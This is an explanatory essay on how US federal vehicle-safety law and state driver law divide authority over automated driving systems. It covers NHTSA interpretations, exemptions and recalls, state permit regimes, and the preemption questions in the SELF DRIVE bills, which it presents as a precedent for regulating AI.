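# Federal Vehicle Rules, State Driver Rules: Automated Driving as a Precedent for Dividing Authority over AI

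## How US law separates the vehicle from the driver

In the United States, the federal government regulates how companies design and build motor vehicles, while the states license drivers, write traffic laws and police the roads. Software that can drive upsets this division because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's work. The division is also a possible precedent for artificial intelligence in general, in which the federal government would regulate how companies develop AI models and the states would regulate how people use them. The usefulness of that precedent depends on how the division works for ordinary cars, where it is less clear-cut than "federal vehicle, state driver" suggests.

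US states have a general power, called the police power, to legislate for their residents' health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no equivalent and can act only where the Constitution grants it authority. It regulates vehicles under its authority over commerce between states. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and much of the argument over who regulates cars is about how far preemption extends.

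### The federal process

Federal vehicle rules rest on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which Congress passed in 1966 to reduce traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause. The Act's definitions focus on the vehicle. It defines "motor vehicle safety", in the text reproduced in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2008), as vehicle performance that protects the public from unreasonable risk, including the risk of accidents that arise from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. The definition does not depend on how well a person drives.

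The agency in charge is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation. It begins by writing Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), each of which sets a minimum level of performance. A standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms, so that passing depends on measurements rather than opinion. In one test under Standard 208, which covers occupant protection, a vehicle carrying a belted dummy the size of an average man is crashed at up to 35 miles per hour, and the dummy's chest compression must stay below a set limit. More than 60 standards were in force when NHTSA (2020) published a notice on its test procedures.

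The manufacturer then certifies its own vehicles. Nobody may sell a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks the manufacturer's certification, which takes the form of a label on the vehicle. The manufacturer must take reasonable care before certifying, but it need not run NHTSA's tests. Simulations or engineering analysis can be enough, and NHTSA may expect less of a small company than of a large one. (The agency took a stricter line in a 2016 letter to Google about cars without steering wheels, and withdrew it in 2020.)

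Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal official approves them before they go on sale. NHTSA checks afterwards, typically by buying new vehicles and testing them.

NHTSA also has defect authority, the power to require the recall of a vehicle or part that poses an unreasonable safety risk, even if no standard covers it. When asked about aftermarket seat covers, for example, the agency replied that no standard applied directly to them, so manufacturers had nothing to certify. Manufacturers must still keep their products free of safety-related defects. A company that finds a defect must notify the agency, owners and dealers and provide a remedy.

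So companies can introduce a new design without waiting for permission, and a dangerous one may reach the public before the regulator has examined it. NHTSA's authority over defects partly makes up for the lack of prior approval. That authority matters most for novel technology, because NHTSA has usually not written a standard for it yet.

### What the states control

The federal ban on selling noncompliant vehicles stops applying after the first purchase, and states do most of the regulating once the vehicle is on the road. Amanda Essex and Ben Husch, of the National Conference of State Legislatures, gave the usual list of state powers in Mobility Engineering's *Automated Driving*: driver education and licensing, traffic law, vehicle registration, insurance and liability, law enforcement and emergency response, and safety inspections. In early 2026 the insurers' association NAMIC urged Congress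 to leave registration, licensing, operation, insurance and liability with the states, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026).

A person needs a state's permission before driving, but a manufacturer can sell a new car model without getting anyone's permission first.

Civil liability gives states a say over vehicles as well as drivers. Much of it is common law, which judges have built up case by case. Someone hurt in a crash can sue the other driver for negligence and the manufacturer over a dangerous design. In a suit against the manufacturer, a state jury may decide that the company should have built the car differently. If enough juries agree, their verdicts in effect set a design rule for manufacturers, even though no regulator adopted it.

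### When federal law displaces state law

Federal law can preempt state law expressly or by implication, according to *Federal Preemption*, a guide for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023). Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer displacement from a federal law's structure and purpose. They may find that federal regulation is so pervasive that it occupies a whole field, that complying with both laws is impossible, or that the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

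Supporters of broad preemption want uniform rules for companies that sell nationally, and they trust the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to be able to experiment, and they value state lawsuits for deterring harms that regulators failed to foresee. Courts sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, though Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

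The Supreme Court has held that federal law prevents states from regulating locomotive equipment. Congress wrote a much narrower rule for cars. Section 30103(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Relationship to other laws*, bars a state from setting a different standard for a vehicle or its equipment when a federal standard is in effect and applies to "the same aspect of performance." Even then, the state may adopt and enforce an identical standard, and it may set a higher standard for vehicles it buys for its own use.

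If NHTSA has a standard in force on how quickly a car must stop, a state cannot require every new car to stop sooner. But the clause lets a state write its own standard for a feature that NHTSA has no standard on. Courts have followed this wording. A 2022 opinion of the Maryland Attorney General, excerpted in the citation index Syfert, cites two appeals court decisions from 1969 that read "aspect of performance" as an item or category of equipment. It also cites *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), where the suspension of a federal standard had ended express preemption on that standard's subject.

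This clause does not preempt state rules on a feature that NHTSA has not regulated, whether NHTSA decided against regulating it or never got as far as deciding. States may act unless a court finds an implied conflict.

### The savings clause, *Geier* and *Williamson*

Congress also wrote a savings clause, which preserves some state law despite preemption. Under section 30103(e), compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law." The clause appears to let a state jury hold a company liable for leaving out airbags, even though the preemption clause bars the state legislature from requiring them where the federal standard makes them optional.

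The Supreme Court decided such a case in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The 1984 version of Standard 208 required passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part, and let manufacturers choose among airbags, automatic seatbelts and other systems. The plaintiffs sought damages because their car had no airbag. The Court held that the savings clause exempts common-law suits from the express preemption clause but not from implied preemption, so a suit can still fail if it obstructs a federal objective.

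This suit did, because a verdict that in effect required airbags would have defeated the Department of Transportation's plan. The department had deliberately sought a mix of devices on the road. It feared a public backlash against compulsory airbags, having already seen one against ignition interlocks, which kept a car from starting until the occupant buckled up. It worried that airbags could injure children and that owners would not pay to replace them. It also hoped that variety would lead to cheaper and safer designs.

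Lower courts then read *Geier* broadly, as if any choice in a federal standard shielded the manufacturer that made it. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). In 2002 another vehicle had struck the Williamson family's minivan head on. Thanh Williamson, who was in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died, while Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who wore lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The 1989 version of Standard 208 allowed either kind of belt in the aisle seat, and the California courts relied on *Geier* to dismiss the family's suit.

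The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The department had left this choice open mainly because it thought that lap-and-shoulder belts in inner rear seats would not be worth their cost. It believed the belts would improve safety, and it was not trying to preserve a variety of belt types. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, reasoned that many federal safety rules involve a similar cost judgment, and that if this alone were enough to block lawsuits, all such minimum standards would become maximums. The Court also gave weight to the government's view that the standard did not preempt the suit, as it had given weight to the government's opposite view in *Geier*.

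Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained the test in a concurrence, writing that a suit fails only where the agency needed manufacturers to have a choice in order to reach a regulatory goal. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but not the method. He thought the savings clause settled the matter on its own, and complained that the only difference between the two cases was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators.

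Thomas has a point. Nobody could have predicted the two outcomes from the text of Standard 208, which offered manufacturers a choice both times. The outcomes differed because of the reasons the department gave when it wrote each version and what government lawyers told the Court years later. An agency can block state lawsuits if it explains why companies must stay free to choose, but merely declining to require something usually won't be enough.

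### Why the line held, and where it blurred

The division was workable because a car and its driver are separate things to regulate. A car leaves the factory with properties that instruments can measure, and those properties are the same in every state. An examiner can test a driver, a police officer can pull them over, and a court can take away their license. NHTSA could therefore design crash tests without deciding who should get a license, and states could set speed limits without having to consider airbags.

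Still, the separation was never complete. The 1966 Act itself had a section on a national register of drivers, which Congress later replaced with a separate statute, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023). The federal government is much more involved in regulating truck drivers. States issue commercial licenses, but under federal rules. In June 2026, for example, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, dropped its requirement that commercial license holders report their own traffic violations to their home state (Covington, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026). The requirement had become redundant because federal rules have required state licensing agencies to exchange violation records electronically since 2024.

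Congress has also used federal highway grants to influence state traffic law. In 2000 it told states to make driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent an offense or lose part of their grants. Every state complied, though the laws formally remained state traffic laws. Congress has limited state liability law as well. Since 2005 a state may not hold a rental company liable for a customer's crash merely because the company owns the car, although state insurance requirements still apply.

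States also regulate vehicles, not just drivers. A state inspector does so by failing a car for worn brakes, and a jury does so, in effect, by finding a seatbelt design unreasonable. These overlaps caused conflict, but everyone involved could still distinguish the driver from the vehicle.

### Automated driving systems

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task, at least under defined conditions. Regulators classify driving technology using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes its six levels. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. Level 1 gives sustained help with steering or speed. Level 2 helps with both, but the human must supervise throughout.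 At Level 3, the system drives in limited conditions, and a human must take over when it reaches those limits. Level 4 systems, such as the robotaxis in Phoenix and Los Angeles, need no human within their limits. Level 5 would work everywhere, but nobody has deployed it. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS.

An ADS falls under both federal vehicle law and state driver law. Congress defined motor vehicle equipment to include any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured. On a plain reading, that includes the driving software, which makes it subject to NHTSA's standards and defect authority. The software also chooses the vehicle's speed, changes lanes and yields to pedestrians, conduct that state licensing and traffic laws exist to control. States began passing statutes on self-driving vehicles in 2011.

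## How federal regulators came to treat software as the driver

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the federal safety standards applied to a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The company was developing such a car, in which a "self-driving system" (now called an ADS) would make every driving decision. Google argued that leaving out the controls was safer. It expected the software to make the best choices consistently, and it worried that passengers would try to overrule the software if they had a pedal or a turn-signal stalk.

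The standards are written for cars with human drivers. Many require a device to be within the driver's reach or view, and federal regulations define the driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system." Nobody in Google's car would fit that definition. Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, Google had to know what these provisions meant before it could put a certification label on the car.

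Google proposed three readings and wanted different ones for different provisions. NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for such a car, so provisions mentioning a driver would not apply. The agency could read "driver" as the software. Or it could read "driver's position" as the left front seat, whether or not the person sitting there could control the car.

### The 2016 letter to Google

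In a February 4 letter from its chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, NHTSA (2016) answered that the software was the driver. It argued that even a passenger who found the steering system and sat directly behind it would be unable to drive Google's car, so no passenger could be the driver. NHTSA thought it more reasonable to say that the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving."

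Treating software as the driver fits the purpose of the definition better than its wording, because software is neither an occupant nor seated. NHTSA said it would consider amending the definition.

The answer also gave Google only limited help. Even with the software counted as the driver, Google still had to show that it could meet a standard written for a human. NHTSA conceded that writing new rules can be too slow for technology that changes quickly. But an interpretation cannot rewrite a regulation, only clarify it, so the result depended on the wording of each standard.

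Some provisions were fairly easy to apply to a car driven by software. One standard requires the service brake "to be depressed" before a car with an automatic transmission shifts out of park. NHTSA agreed that this wording does not require a human foot, though it wanted to know more about how the software would apply the brake. The rule that every vehicle must have a driver's seat did not require Google to provide one for a computer. Where a standard uses "driver's side" only to identify one side of the car, NHTSA let Google treat the left side as the driver's side, as is customary.

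Other provisions mention parts of the body. Standard 135, on the brakes of cars and light trucks, requires a foot control for the service brakes. Google said its software would brake electronically and stop the car as well as the standard required. NHTSA replied that the system had "neither feet nor hands" and that good braking could not override the plain text. The lighting standard raised the same problem because it requires a headlamp switch that the driver operates by hand or foot. Google needed either a new rule or an exemption for these provisions. NHTSA did confirm that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

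The remaining difficulty was testing. Standard 111 requires mirrors and a rearview image so that the driver can see behind the car. Google proposed that its car should pass if the sensors gave the software at least an equivalent view. NHTSA accepted that the information could go to the software, but it had no test for whether a computer receives as much information as a person looking in a mirror. Its existing procedure depends on the position of the driver's eyes, which the software doesn't have. NHTSA held that Google could not certify compliance with a standard unless the agency had a way to check it.

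In several footnotes, NHTSA also suggested that Google might "wish to reconsider" its belief that nobody would ever need a pedal or a steering wheel. Some rules about the driver exist partly to protect a person in a particular seat. The seatbelt standard, for example, requires a belt warning at the driver's position. When software drives, a passenger might sit there or anywhere else, so NHTSA recommended a warning for every occupied seat.

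In December 2020, NHTSA concluded that it had misread the 1966 Act and stopped requiring that vehicles be testable exactly as its procedures specified. Some manufacturers had continued to certify vehicles that did not meet this requirement, while others had felt unable to. NHTSA's notice gave two examples of what the change did and did not affect. The test for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a set pattern. A car without a steering wheel cannot take that test, but its manufacturer may now certify it using simulations or another way of controlling the car, provided the manufacturer takes reasonable care. Standard 135, however, requires a brake pedal, so a manufacturer that omits it still needs an exemption or a change in the rule.

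The 2016 letter concerned only federal standards. NHTSA did not decide whether software needs a state license, whom police should ticket when the car runs a red light, or who pays after a crash. A state can accept that the software is the driver under Standard 135 and still treat the owner or manufacturer as the driver under its own traffic code. NHTSA also limited the letter to the design Google had described and reserved the right to change or revoke it.

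### Bad driving as a defect

The most important statement in the letter is probably a footnote that classifies the "AI driver" as motor vehicle equipment under the 1966 Act. Under that classification, bad driving by the AI can be a defect, because NHTSA's defect authority covers equipment.

A person who drives past a stop sign breaks state law, and the car's performance is not at issue, but when an ADS does it, the vehicle itself has performed badly. The Act defines safety in terms of the vehicle's performance, which now includes driving, so Congress did not have to amend it to cover such errors.

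NHTSA has used its defect authority in this way. Its 2025 letter to the robotaxi company Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, announced an investigation into whether Waymo's ADS follows traffic laws about school buses. Waymo has since recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* noted that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software over how it handled heavy smoke.

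In all of these cases, NHTSA and the companies had to deal with how the software drove rather than with a broken part. Driving behavior used to be the responsibility of state police and licensing offices. The standard in the school-bus investigation even comes from state laws on stopping for school buses.

A recall can accomplish more than a traffic stop because it can change the software in every car that runs it. But recalls usually come after something has gone wrong, and a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" does not specify in advance how well a company's cars must handle a construction zone. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. He could not cite a federal standard, and the agency planned meetings with the developers instead.

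### The September 2016 policy

Seven months after the letter, the Department of Transportation and NHTSA published the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which included a voluntary safety assessment with 15 topics. The department asked companies to document, among other things, where their systems were meant to operate, how the systems detected and responded to objects, what they did after a failure and how the companies had validated them. Companies could choose their own methods as long as they met the objective, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety*.

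The policy also included a model for state laws, which listed the responsibilities of each level of government and followed the familiar division between vehicle and driver. Software was new to this division, and NHTSA placed it on the federal side by interpreting "vehicle" and "equipment" to include the hardware and software of highly automated vehicles. The department wrote that it "strongly encourages" states to leave regulation of these vehicles' performance to the federal government. A state that chose to regulate performance anyway should consult NHTSA and follow the model.

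The department could only ask, because NHTSA did not yet have a standard for how an ADS drives, and section 30103(b) therefore did not preempt state rules on the subject.

Light (2017) named this approach in *Advisory Nonpreemption*. Under advisory nonpreemption, an agency announces in informal guidance that it has authority over a subject, leaves the states free to regulate for now, and sets a date to reconsider. Light defended it as a way to keep the division of power flexible while nobody knows how a technology will develop, and thought that flexibility was worth some temporary uncertainty.

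NHTSA expected to revisit the policy after a year. Ten years later, the US Department of Transportation was still promising "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, issued on September 3, 2026. The policy gave states advance notice of a federal claim to regulate ADS performance, but without a standard, NHTSA had little to enforce against a state that ignored it.

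### Removing the pedals

In 2026 NHTSA began work on the rule changes it had told Google would be necessary. In March it proposed to drop the requirements for windshield wipers and defrosting in automated vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA reasoned that these systems exist so that a person can see the road, and it expected that dropping the requirements would not harm safety. In 2016 it had raised the possibility that Google's car did not need wipers.

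On June 26, more than ten years after the letter, NHTSA proposed removing the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an ADS will ever drive. The proposal would drop the assumption that a human presses the pedal but keep the limits on stopping distance. Cars with manual controls would remain under the existing rules. NHTSA later extended the comment period by 30 days, into late August. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the old requirement applies until a final rule takes effect.

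Federal standards do not require a steering wheel, as NHTSA told Google in 2016. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) nonetheless reported that Morrison was considering ending such a requirement. A week later, Morrison said that the standards contain only "indirect references" to a steering wheel.

None of these proposals covers how well the software drives. NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary program for manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles that would have covered safety, transparency and evaluation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, complained of "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment before there was evidence that the vehicles were safe.

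Chase objects partly to the order of the changes. NHTSA is dropping the requirements for mirrors and pedals several years before it expects to have a federal test of the software's competence. It makes sense to stop requiring mirrors for a computer, but mirrors and pedals were there to help human drivers, whose competence the states checked.

### Zoox's exemption

In 2022 Zoox certified that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, complied with federal vehicle standards. NHTSA disagreed. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, but recognized NHTSA's position that the standards require hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. In August 2025 NHTSA gave the company an exemption for demonstrations.

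A year later, NHTSA (2026) granted a commercial exemption. It excuses the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windshield wipers, from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years but may not sell any to the public (Carrier Management, 2026). Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles when NHTSA granted the exemption.

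To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. It made that comparison narrowly, without asking whether the software drives as well as a person. The agency might check, for example, whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. In a passage that Axios quoted, NHTSA explained that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that in an exemption decision it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance."

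So ten years after NHTSA recognized software as the driver, it could not make good driving a condition of finding the vehicle safe enough, but it did regulate the driving through the terms of the exemption. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures. This arrangement looks rather like a learner's permit, but NHTSA can impose it only because Zoox left out the pedals and therefore needed an exemption. A robotaxi with pedals, like those in Waymo's current fleet, needs no exemption to which NHTSA could attach such terms.

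The exemption also left open what the states may require. Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California on their conditions for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla chose not to ask for an exemption. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting every applicable standard.

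NHTSA opened an investigation of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

That argument resembles one of the readings Google proposed in 2015, in which a provision about the driver does not apply when nobody is driving. NHTSA instead treated the software as the driver, so the provisions still applied, including a foot-control rule that Google could not meet. NHTSA repeated in 2020 that no one could certify a car without a brake pedal under the existing text, and it took a similar position with Zoox. Tesla would need to explain why the Cybercab is different.

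Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora, thought the Zoox decision would help Tesla. He told Axios that NHTSA had now put on record that ADS performance is not central to meeting the standards. He is right, and so Tesla does not have to defend its camera-only driving system to certify the car. But the obvious obstacle to certification is the missing pedal, which has nothing to do with how well the car drives.

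A new brake rule would not automatically solve the problem for Cybercabs that Tesla has already built, because a vehicle must meet the standards in effect on the day it was made. An exemption might, because NHTSA has announced a rule that would let its administrator apply an exemption to vehicles built before it took effect.

### A federal driving test

NHTSA intends to regulate the driving itself. Morrison said in July 2026 that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies", the driving abilities that an ADS must show, along with tests to measure them. It would begin by asking the public and the industry for comments. Claims Journal reported that Morrison hoped to finish before President Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. But NHTSA is working on the standards with a consortium linked to SAE, and Axios described this in August 2026 as a three-year effort, which would run past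 the end of the term.

The law makes the job harder because a federal standard must use objective terms. Morrison also wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. Engineers can fix the speed, barrier and dummy in a crash test, but construction zones differ in their cones, signs and workers, and some of those differences matter. If NHTSA stages a few fixed scenarios, companies can tune their software to pass them. Broader testing would make it harder to give manufacturers the certainty Morrison promised.

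States can license people after a short road test because examiners assume that someone who can yield and change lanes will also know what to do about a fire truck. Robotaxis have had trouble with school buses and emergency crews, which suggests that nobody should assume the same of software.

A standard of this kind would legally require what the department could only request in 2016. If NHTSA adopted one on stopping for school buses, section 30103(b) would bar states from setting a different performance standard for the vehicle on that point. State traffic laws that require every driver to stop for the bus would presumably survive, because they govern conduct on the road. But when an ADS is driving, its conduct on the road is also the vehicle's performance, so a court would have to decide which of the two a state was regulating.

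## How states and Congress have divided authority over driving software

State traffic laws place duties on drivers, so a state that lets cars drive themselves has to decide who the driver is. NHTSA told Google that the software is the driver, but that does little to help states, because software cannot pay a fine or appear in court. States have therefore looked for a person or company to hold responsible.

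In 2011, Nevada became the first state to pass a law on autonomous vehicles. Assembly Bill 511 required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for these vehicles and create a license endorsement for the people who operate them. The department's rules define the operator as whoever causes the system to engage, even if that person is not in the car. This definition suits an owner who presses a button and stops watching the road, but it fits a robotaxi poorly because the person who starts the trip may be a paying passenger.

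By the end of the 2010s, the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 29 states, plus the District of Columbia, with statutes on autonomous vehicles, and more states have passed them since. The count slightly overstates how much states had legislated on automated driving, because some of those statutes only let trucks with linked controls follow each other closely.

### California, Texas and the uniform act

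California requires a company to get a permit before it tests or deploys automated vehicles on public roads. Under a 2012 statute and the rules that followed it, the state's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. To get a deployment permit, a company must certify that its vehicle meets federal standards or has an exemption, and that the software can follow California's traffic laws. It must also have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. To charge for robotaxi rides, it also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

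The permits give California something close to the power to take away a driver's license. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise recalled its software in November.

California took longer to decide how police should handle a single traffic violation by a driverless car. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn, stopped it, found nobody to ticket and told the company. Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, so it matters mainly as evidence when the DMV reviews the manufacturer's permit. The same law lets emergency officials tell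 a company to keep its cars out of an area, and gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to comply.

The labor group Teamsters California sued the DMV in August 2026 over its new regulations, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

Texas began with a much lighter law. Its 2017 statute treats the owner of an engaged ADS as the operator for the purpose of traffic law, and treats the system itself as licensed. The car had to be insured, carry a recording device and be capable of obeying traffic laws, but no state office checked the software or issued a permit. The statute also barred cities and other local bodies from regulating how automated vehicles operate.

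In 2025 Texas moved partway toward California's approach. A company that wants to run driverless vehicles commercially now needs authorization from the state's DMV, which can suspend or revoke it if the vehicles endanger the public. Authorization rests largely on the company's own statement that its vehicles meet the legal requirements and on its plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) presented the law to local viewers in June. In March a Waymo car had tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane, and in April another had driven into flood water, which led Waymo to recall about 3,500 vehicles.

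The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, proposed another answer in 2019. Under its Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a company must declare itself the "automated driving provider" for particular vehicles and show some qualification for the role, such as having helped develop the system. Once the state recognizes it, the company is legally the driver of those vehicles whenever they drive themselves.

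The choice among these designs matters little for Waymo, which both develops the software and runs the fleet. It would matter more if a taxi firm bought self-driving cars from a manufacturer and one ran a red light. Texas's 2017 law could hold the taxi firm responsible if it owned the driving system as well as the car, even though only the developer can correct the code. California would hold the manufacturer responsible as the permit holder. Under the uniform act, a company would already have declared to the state that it accepted the driver's duties. That seems the cleanest arrangement, but most states have written their own laws.

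### Waymo and the school buses

Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and fines those who don't between $500 and $1,250. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses. The city's school district, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 19 cases by November 20. In one case, a child had just crossed in front of the bus and was still in the road.

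Local officials could cite Waymo for each violation but could not prevent more. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. The district could not require this because of the 2017 ban on local regulation. The state had no permit to suspend because its 2025 authorization requirement was not yet in operation.

NHTSA had opened its defect investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. In a December 3 letter, the agency cited Austin's count of violations and asked Waymo about the district's report that five of them had happened after the company said it had updated its software. Waymo then filed a recall covering just over 3,000 vehicles. Waymo said it had installed the corrected software by November 17, so the recall recorded an existing fix with the federal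 government and put it under federal supervision.

Austin reported more violations in December 2025 and January 2026 despite the fix. Also in January, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, opened its own inquiry.

In this case the federal government had the stronger remedy, a recall, but most of the incidents were discovered because the school district had put cameras on its buses. No crash had occurred that would have triggered a report. Texas law already required the cars to be capable of stopping, but neither level of government had checked before they arrived that they would.

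### The 2017 bills

Congress tried to redraw the division in 2017. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act that September. The Senate's AV START Act got through committee but never received a floor vote.

Unlike section 30103(b), both bills would have barred states from regulating the "design, construction, or performance" of highly automated vehicles even where NHTSA had no standard. NHTSA had no standard for how an ADS drives, so the bills would have removed state rules on that subject without replacing them, at least for a while.

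Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, criticized the Senate version in Robohub's *The senate's automated driving bill could squash state authority* (2017). The bill's preemption clause covered nine subjects, including a vehicle's "capabilities" and how it accounts for applicable laws. Smith argued that, on a plain reading, a state could still penalize speeding in a conventional car but not in an automated one, and could no longer deregister an unsafe automated vehicle. Smith did not explain why, but an ADS performs by driving, so a law that limits its speed regulates its performance.

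Smith's second objection was to the words "subject to" in the Senate bill. The bill said that nothing in its preemption section would exempt a company from common-law liability, which resembles the savings clause in existing law. But this provision was "subject to" the ban on state rules, so the ban would prevail where the two conflicted. Lawsuits would have survived if the drafters had written "notwithstanding" instead. Smith acknowledged that the senators might not have intended the ban to override liability.

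Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who favor lighter regulation of new technology, call such fears "rubbish." In R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, they argue that states and localities would have remained free to regulate road safety, mostly as before, because the federal bills dealt only with design, construction and performance. They do not blame the bills' opponents for all of the more than 278,000 deaths in US motor vehicle crashes from 2018 to 2024, but they believe that passing the bills would have sped up deployment and saved many lives.

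Their reply works better for the House bill than for the Senate's. The House bill expressly kept state authority over traffic, licensing, registration and insurance, except where a state used it to impose an unreasonable restriction on the vehicle's design or performance. Smith, too, called its preemption language modest. But saying that the Senate bill covered only performance doesn't resolve the dispute, which was over how much "performance" covers once a computer is driving. The point about lives saved supports having a federal law but doesn't show how broad its preemption needed to be.

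### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in the House on February 5, 2026, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case before selling an ADS or a vehicle equipped with one. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to turn the requirement into a federal safety standard. If it missed the deadline, it would have to explain why in a report to Congress.

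The safety case must describe the system's hardware and software, the conditions in which it is meant to drive, the hazard analyses behind it and the criteria the manufacturer used to judge that it performs well enough. It must also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. The ADS has to recognize when it is leaving the conditions it was built for. It has to respond to pedestrians, emergency crews and school buses. A Level 4 or 5 system must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. The manufacturer also needs a plan against cyberattacks. (The drafting is rough in places. The bill sends readers to the wrong paragraph for this list.)

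One competency is that the ADS "can comply with any applicable State or local traffic law." This ties federal law to state law more closely than the 1966 Act does. Texas would still decide when a car must stop for a school bus, and its police would still enforce the rule. But federal law would require a manufacturer to explain, before selling the car, how its software could obey Texas's rule. If Texas changed the rule, the federal requirement would change with it.

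The requirement's effect would depend on who reads the safety case. The manufacturer would write and keep it, and NHTSA could ask to see it. At a January hearing on the draft, Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, objected that manufacturers would not have to submit safety cases to the government routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. The requirement would be another form of self-certification, with a weaker check, because NHTSA has no equivalent of a crash test for a manufacturer's argument about school buses.

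The preemption clause does not use the word "performance." States could not prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling or introducing into interstate commerce a vehicle that has a safety case. They also could not require manufacturers to report crashes that fall under a new federal reporting system, though state agencies would get access to the federal data. The clause preserves common-law liability without the phrase "subject to" that troubled Smith. It also does not preempt state laws on traffic, registration, inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection or the environment.

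Licensing is missing from that list, although the 2017 House bill had included it, so it is unclear what would happen to California's permits. California could argue that it regulates who may operate on its roads, and that any company is free to sell there. A robotaxi company could answer that it does not sell its cars, so a state that keeps them off the road has in effect prohibited it from introducing them into commerce. Each argument has some merit, and a court would have to choose between them.

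The reporting ban covers only crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to a hospital or involve hitting a pedestrian. The Austin cars did not hit anyone, so a state could apparently still make companies report violations like theirs, and California's notices of noncompliance would probably survive.

The list of preserved powers also has a gap, because it limits only the new clause. Section 30103(b) would remain unchanged and would apply once NHTSA used its power under the bill to define a competency in a safety standard. The bill therefore leaves the problem Smith raised for NHTSA and the courts to deal with later.

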